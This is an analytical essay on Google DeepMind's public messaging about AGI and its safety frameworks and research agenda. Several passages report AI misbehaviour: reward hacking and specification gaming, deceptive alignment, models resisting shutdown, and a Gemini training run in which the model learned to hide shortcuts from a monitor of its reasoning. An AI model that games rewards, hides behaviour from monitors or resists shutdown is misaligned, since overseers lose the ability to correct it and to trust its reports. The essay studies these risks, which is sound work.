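Hassabis gave his fullest account of the path to AGI in a post of 10 March 2026 for the tenth anniversary of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. He named three ingredients that he thought would be critical: Gemini's world models, built from text, images, audio, video and code; AlphaGo's search and planning methods; and the use of specialised tools. For example, a general model that needed the shape of a protein could use AlphaFold instead of working it out alone.

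Hassabis's best evidence for combining language models with AlphaZero's methods of learning and search comes from mathematics. AlphaProof, which combined them, reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad together with AlphaGeometry 2. A version of Gemini later reached gold with an approach that Hassabis described as inspired by AlphaGo. These results are strong, but computers can often check whether a mathematical answer is right, so they are weaker evidence about fields where answers are harder to check, including most of the science he hopes AGI will transform.

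Tool use also changes the role of DeepMind's narrow systems in its account of AGI, where AlphaFold becomes a component of the general system. Hassabis wrote that the laboratory's scientific models are impressive but "highly specialized", and that limitless clean energy or cures for poorly understood diseases will need general systems that can connect different subjects.

AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game in Seoul looked like a mistake to professional commentators, but it proved decisive about a hundred moves later. Hassabis called it a glimpse of original thinking, then set a higher standard of creativity for AGI, which he said should be able to invent a game "as deep and elegant, and as worthy of study as Go". This test is very demanding because almost no human being has invented a game that good, so a system could match most people at most cognitive tasks and still fail. There is also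 no obvious way to score it, since people took centuries to find out how much there was to study in Go.

Hassabis had called AlphaGo's victory a small but significant step in 2016, but he now wrote that it had heralded the modern era of AI. AGI, which had been "still a long way" off, was now "on the horizon". He also remembered knowing at the moment of victory that the technology was ready for science, though at the time he had written of hopes. Some of this is the generosity usual in anniversary posts, and AlphaFold did bear out those hopes. He gave AGI much the same purpose in both posts and named no risks in either.

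The phrase "on the horizon" still gave no date. A week later, Burnell and Kelly wrote on The Keyword that it was hard to know how close AGI was. The two posts are compatible, because a person can believe AGI is near without knowing how near. But someone who read only the first post would have come away with a rather different idea of what Google DeepMind knew than someone who read only the second.

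### Why the term came back

Technical progress is the explanation closest to Hassabis's own. When Gemini 2.0 came out, he told Axios that agents were an important intermediate step towards AGI, because AGI must "reason, break down problems and carry out actions in the world". That would make a launch about agents a sensible place to mention AGI. Axios' *Gemini 2.0 is the next chapter for Google AI* also reports his view that DeepMind had been building agents since its early work on games. In the same interview, though, he said that simply enlarging language models was bringing diminishing returns and that AGI probably needed two or three more breakthroughs as big as the Transformer, so the term's return did not reflect a belief on his part that existing methods were enough.

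His account of what was missing for AGI later changed. The universal-assistant post of May 2025 still referred to breakthroughs left to "invent". By March 2026, he was listing ingredients that DeepMind already had, at least in early form, and only true originality seemed to need "something more". In May 2026, he called agents a "practice run" for AGI, and Axios linked his shorter forecasts to growing confidence in the industry's technical approach. Gemini's score on Humanity's Last Exam had also doubled between March and November 2025.

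Technical progress can explain why Hassabis spoke of AGI with more confidence, but it is a poor guide to which launch posts mention AGI. Gemini 2.5 was a real advance in reasoning and Gemini 3.5 was built for agents, yet Kavukcuoglu presented both without using the term.

Competition is a plausible motive for mentioning AGI, but the evidence is circumstantial. In December 2023 Google compared Gemini with GPT-4. *Google unveils a more capable Gemini Pro AI* (Kahn, 2024) described the February 2024 release as a search for an edge over OpenAI and other rivals. In October 2026 *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (Slashdot, 2026) quoted a Reuters report that Google was trying to regain ground against OpenAI and Anthropic after months of delays. A company in that position might well want its models to look like steps towards something larger, and Kahn had suggested in 2021 that the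 pursuit of AGI helps to attract talent. But the rivalry lasted throughout the period, so while it may have raised the pressure to use the term, it cannot explain why some launches mentioned AGI and others did not.

The gaps match who signed each post much better. From December 2024 to May 2026, AGI appears in all three of the posts in the table that carry Hassabis's name and in neither of the two that Kavukcuoglu signed alone. This is a small sample, and it does not explain why the term returned, since Hassabis also signed the posts for Gemini 1.0 and 1.5. Kavukcuoglu also uses the term elsewhere. He put it in a headline in 2021, and Google's *Be in the know of what's next* promotes a podcast about Gemini 3 under his words "This Is How We Are Going to Build AGI". In a later episode on Google's page, he again discusses "building AGI".

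Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu seem more likely to have divided the work than to have held different beliefs about AGI. Hassabis signed the posts that told a large story, while Kavukcuoglu's solo posts described what a model could do for its users. The evidence suggests that the term AGI returned to the posts because Hassabis grew more confident, and that whether a post mentioned it depended on the kind of post, and therefore on who signed it. Competition may have encouraged both.

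The company made this division official in August 2026, when Pichai and Hassabis announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would stop running Google DeepMind day to day and become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Pichai made Hassabis responsible for "actively shaping the future of AGI" and Kavukcuoglu responsible for developing Gemini. Hassabis told staff that he felt AGI was "close at hand". Kavukcuoglu signed both Gemini 4 posts that autumn. If he continues to sign them alone, Google's launch posts could mention AGI less often in the years when Hassabis expects it to arrive.

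## AGI as something to prepare for, 2025 and after

Google's launch posts devoted at most one sentence to AGI. DeepMind's best-known safety posts before 2025 did not devote even one to it, although they described many of the dangers people associate with AGI.

One such danger is an AI system that follows its instructions literally but does not do what its designers intended. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, so it flipped the brick over. Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 such cases, and warned that a very advanced system could take over the computer it runs on and set its own reward. Legg, who had done much to popularise the term AGI, was one of the nine authors, but they did not use that term and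 wrote only of "more advanced agents".

In May 2023, a month after the merger, Shevlane (2023) wrote in *An early warning system for novel AI risks* about "extreme risks" from general-purpose models that might learn to deceive people, carry out cyberattacks or design weapons. Shevlane wanted developers to test whether a model could do such things and whether it was inclined to. The post announced a paper with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, who may have found it easier to agree on the term "general-purpose" than on "AGI".

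A year later, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) turned this kind of testing into company rules. DeepMind would define "Critical Capability Levels", the points at which a model could play a part in severe harm. It would test its models often enough to get some warning before they reached one, then tighten security and restrict misuse. The rules covered autonomy, biological threats, cyber threats, and AI that speeds up AI research, but did not mention AGI. Dragan, King and Dafoe feared that the last of these four risks could escalate unmanageably. A critic suspected, in the Effective Altruism Forum post *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, that DeepMind had rushed the framework out before a summit in Seoul. The critic had heard that the safety team had better plans and hoped to see them on DeepMind's blog.

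The term AGI first appeared with the framework's second version, on 4 February 2025. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) uses it only in the summary line, "stronger security protocols on the path to AGI", and in the conclusion, in the phrase "ahead to AGI". The new version recommended especially strong security for models that could automate AI development. It also addressed deceptive alignment, in which an AI system deliberately undermines human control. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) called such problems "theoretical". DeepMind proposed automated monitoring of models' reasoning as a first defence but did not expect it to be enough for much stronger models.

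None of these rules depends on AGI. A model could cross the threshold for cyberattacks while remaining poor at most other things. DeepMind used the term to tell readers where it thought its work was heading, but it tested for particular capabilities.

### "Taking a responsible path to AGI"

Two months later, *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2 April 2025) took AGI as its subject. It began by defining AGI as AI at human level on most cognitive tasks and forecasting that it "could be here within the coming years". Hassabis's merger note had used almost the same phrase about AI in general, and had qualified its mention of AGI with "ultimately". The 2025 post applied the phrase to the arrival of AGI itself, though "could" kept the forecast tentative.

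The 2025 post begins with the benefits of AGI. Dragan, Rohin Shah, Four Flynn and Legg expect faster medical diagnoses, personalised teaching, and small organisations able to take on problems that now require large institutions. In May 2024, Dragan, King and Dafoe had written that AI "on the horizon" would give society "invaluable tools" for climate change, drug discovery and economic productivity. The 2025 post uses nearly the same sentence, including "invaluable tools", to describe AGI.

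The post then sorts the risks into four areas. Misuse and misalignment are familiar from the 2023 levels paper. Accidents are harms that an AI system causes without realising it, such as overloading a power line it does not know needs repair. Structural risks come from many people, companies and AI systems interacting, with no single one at fault. The post discusses only misuse and misalignment at any length. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), the paper the post announces, explains why: ordinary testing should prevent most accidents, which it calls "mistakes", while structural risks often need new norms or institutions that no single developer can supply.

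The post's example of misalignment is an AI system that is asked to book cinema tickets and hacks into the booking system to take seats that other people already have. This is the same kind of failure as the flipped Lego brick, in a more familiar setting, and at worst it leads to a dispute over seats. Dragan and colleagues also discuss deceptive alignment, which is far more serious, but they give no example of it.

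To prevent misuse, DeepMind proposes to identify dangerous capabilities and keep them from the wrong people, partly by protecting a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. It proposes two defences against misalignment. The first is to train the model to pursue the right goals, which requires people to recognise a good answer. DeepMind's example of the difficulty is AlphaGo's 37th move, which Hassabis later celebrated. People who cannot recognise a brilliant move may not recognise a harmful one either. DeepMind therefore wants AI to help with the judging. In a debate, for example, two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers for a human judge to weigh. In case training fails, the second defence is to have another AI system monitor the model and to use computer security to limit the damage it can do.

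The post also introduces an AGI Safety Council, led by Legg, the Chief AGI Scientist. The council analyses risks, makes recommendations, and works with an older review group that checks projects against Google's AI principles. The post does not say that the council can stop a launch.

### What the paper said and the post did not

The paper has 30 authors and is 145 pages long. Google also published a three-paragraph notice about it on The Keyword, so readers could read about the research in three versions.

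| | Paper | DeepMind's post, 2 April | Google's notice, 3 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AGI can do | Matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks | Matches humans at most cognitive tasks | Same as the post |
| When | "Plausible" by 2030 | "Within the coming years" | "Within the coming years" |
| Worst harm | The permanent destruction of humanity | "Severe harms", undefined | None |
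| AI speeding up AI research | Could become a runaway loop | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Superintelligence | Left to later research | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Dragan and colleagues wrote that with any technology this powerful, "even a small possibility of harm must be taken seriously and prevented". Google's notice on The Keyword had a milder version of the sentence, in which it was essential only that the technology "is developed responsibly".

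The paper plans for "Exceptional AGI", Level 4 of the 2023 scale, and calls it plausible that AI this strong will exist by 2030. The post's definition, shown in the first row, describes a much weaker system, so a reader who applied the 2030 date to it would underestimate what the paper considers plausible by then.

Shah and colleagues describe themselves as "highly uncertain" about timing, and they use 2030 more as a planning assumption than as a prediction. The forecasts they review vary widely. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, whereas users of a forecasting site gave an 80% chance that an AI would pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2029. Shah and colleagues also point out that AI forecasters have a poor record. But the computing power behind the largest models had been growing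 about fourfold a year, and an outside analysis found no technical barrier to a 2030 training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. Because AGI might come soon, they favour safety measures that developers can add quickly to existing methods, and this reasoning requires only that AGI by 2030 be possible.

"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" defines severe harm as harm "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". A self-driving car crash does not count, because fatal crashes happen regularly. Existential risks clearly do, and the paper leaves the cases in between for society to judge. Developers usually release a new technology in stages and fix problems as they appear. Harms on this scale are too severe for that approach, so precautions have to come before there is clear evidence that they are needed. The paper accepts that some of this work may turn out to have been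 unnecessary.

The biggest omission from the post is the runaway loop, in which AI that can do research builds better AI, which does research faster still. Shah and colleagues use a simple economic model to examine whether this could happen with a fixed stock of computers. The outcome depends on *r*, roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Progress keeps accelerating if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Data from computer chess give *r* = 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. In several other fields the middle estimate is above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. The model leaves out the need for experiments, which makes it overestimate the speed of progress, and growth in computing power, which makes it underestimate that speed. Shah and colleagues conclude only that a runaway loop is plausible. They add that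 by the time anyone builds superintelligence, human researchers "may have become obsolete", so each generation of aligned AI would have to help align the next.

The blog post was too short to cover everything in the paper, and DeepMind was not hiding the paper, since the post announced it. But the post had room for four kinds of benefit and a new online course. It also included an example in which AGI might steal a cinema seat, but did not mention that DeepMind had considered human extinction.

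### How the press and the critics took it

Press coverage supplied the missing details but sometimes overstated them. The headline of Nolan's Fortune article, *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030*, presents as a prediction what the paper calls "plausible", and understates the level of skill the paper describes. In the article, Nolan quotes the paper's statements of uncertainty and notes that it does not say how AGI might cause human extinction.

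Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* put the paper in its political context. At an AI summit in Paris that February, Pichai had said that "the biggest risk could be missing out". Legg told Axios that safety had become "a bad word in a certain political sphere", and that AGI "can and should be regulated". That is blunter than the post, which calls for "a coordinated international approach to governance".

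Critics raised different objections. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, called the paper an admirable effort but told Nolan that "much more is needed", because companies were far closer to building such systems than to understanding how to control them. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thought AGI was too loosely defined for rigorous scientific evaluation. Nolan also cited the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had argued that AI based on large language models could not match people across all domains, partly because people learn from far fewer examples.

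Google replied that its approach "can apply to more than one definition of AGI" and that a strict definition was not central to the argument. That is a fair answer about the remedies, since monitoring a model is useful whatever it is called, but a weaker one about the date, because whether AGI is plausible by 2030 depends heavily on what AGI means. Legg and his colleagues made much the same point in 2023 when they set out to define AGI.

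Aguirre's objection is harder to answer. The paper calls itself a research agenda and admits that interpretability, the study of how models work internally, had not yet enabled the hoped-for uses. It also says that governance is "equally if not more important" than the technical work, because a bad actor can always switch to a less careful developer's model.

Critics had a more concrete complaint about Google's conduct that spring. The company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, eight days before the post, without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and limits. Google said the release was experimental and the card would come later. It published a short card in mid-April, which critics said lacked detail. In August, Time reported that 60 British legislators had accused the company of breaking the commitments it made at the Seoul summit, which DeepMind's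 February post had praised. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

The dispute was mostly about disclosure, so it does not show that Google skipped the tests. Calling a model experimental is a reasonable excuse for a prototype, but less so for a model the public could already use. The April post had promised to discuss AGI safety with "the wider AI research community", which is difficult if Google publishes test results weeks after releasing the model.

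### Forecasts with dates

The executives were more specific in interviews than on the blog. In March 2025 Hassabis told NBC News that AGI would probably arrive in five to ten years, which meant 2030 to 2035. Legg's median forecast had long been 2028, according to Nolan, but he signed a post that said only "within the coming years", which fits both 2028 and 2035. Four authors with different forecasts might well agree on such wording.

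Hassabis then shortened his forecast. In May 2026 he told Axios that he still broadly expected AGI around 2030 but now saw 2029 as possible. The Free Press Journal reported that by October he expected it within two to three years. Legg's forecast hardly changed. According to Digg, on 25 November 2026 he put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50% and provisionally estimated it at 65%. The two men may be forecasting different things, since Hassabis requires AGI to have all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind and "minimal" suggests a less demanding standard.

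Over the same period the blog's phrases went from "within the coming years" to "on the horizon". People who read only the posts could not have known that Hassabis had cut several years from the upper end of his forecast range for AGI. He was also choosing words to make people prepare, a purpose that undated phrases in blog posts do little to serve. He told Axios that some of his terms at Google's 2026 conference, where he had spoken of the "foothills of the singularity", were deliberately "a little bit provocative" because he wanted governments and economists to take AGI more seriously.

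### AI that improves AI

The framework posts continued to cover the danger that the April post had left out. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), published that September, added rules for models that could speed up AI research to "potentially destabilizing levels". DeepMind would now review the safety of large internal deployments of such models as well as public launches, because a model can do a lot of damage inside the laboratory that built it. The update also covered AI that manipulates people's beliefs on a large scale and AI that interferes with its operators' ability to shut it down. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) led with the shutdown risk.

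Flynn and colleagues mention AGI only at the end, where they write about capabilities advancing "toward AGI" and "the path to beneficial AGI". They do not mention superintelligence. The closing passage has changed slightly since SiliconANGLE (2025) quoted it on the day of publication, but the reference to AGI was there from the start.

In April 2026 DeepMind updated the same post with a note on version 3.1 of the framework, which introduced lower warning levels for less extreme risks. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis on the Frontier Risk newsletter, welcomed those levels but found the new governance section thin. Its main criticism was that the framework still relied on DeepMind's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders, which was much the same issue as in the earlier dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

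*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) turned from future systems to a current one, which nobody at Google was calling AGI. Neither its title nor its summary line mentions AGI, superintelligence or self-improvement, but the post does report an accident that bears directly on the 2025 plan for AGI. In one sentence of that plan, Shah and colleagues had warned that if developers used a monitor's verdicts to train a model, it might learn to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up. In one of Google's training runs, a penalty for taking shortcuts was applied by mistake to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

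Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the longer document published with the model, discusses self-improvement in its chapter on loss of control. It finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating parts of the work. Decrypt reported that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but people still steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes.

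Six weeks later Kavukcuoglu gave a different impression in an interview, which The News International reported on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. Both statements could be true if AI makes engineers faster without yet speeding up the whole process, which is roughly what Hassabis had meant in May by "soft self-improvement". But it matters which description is more accurate, because the framework's strictest rules depend on how much AI accelerates AI research.
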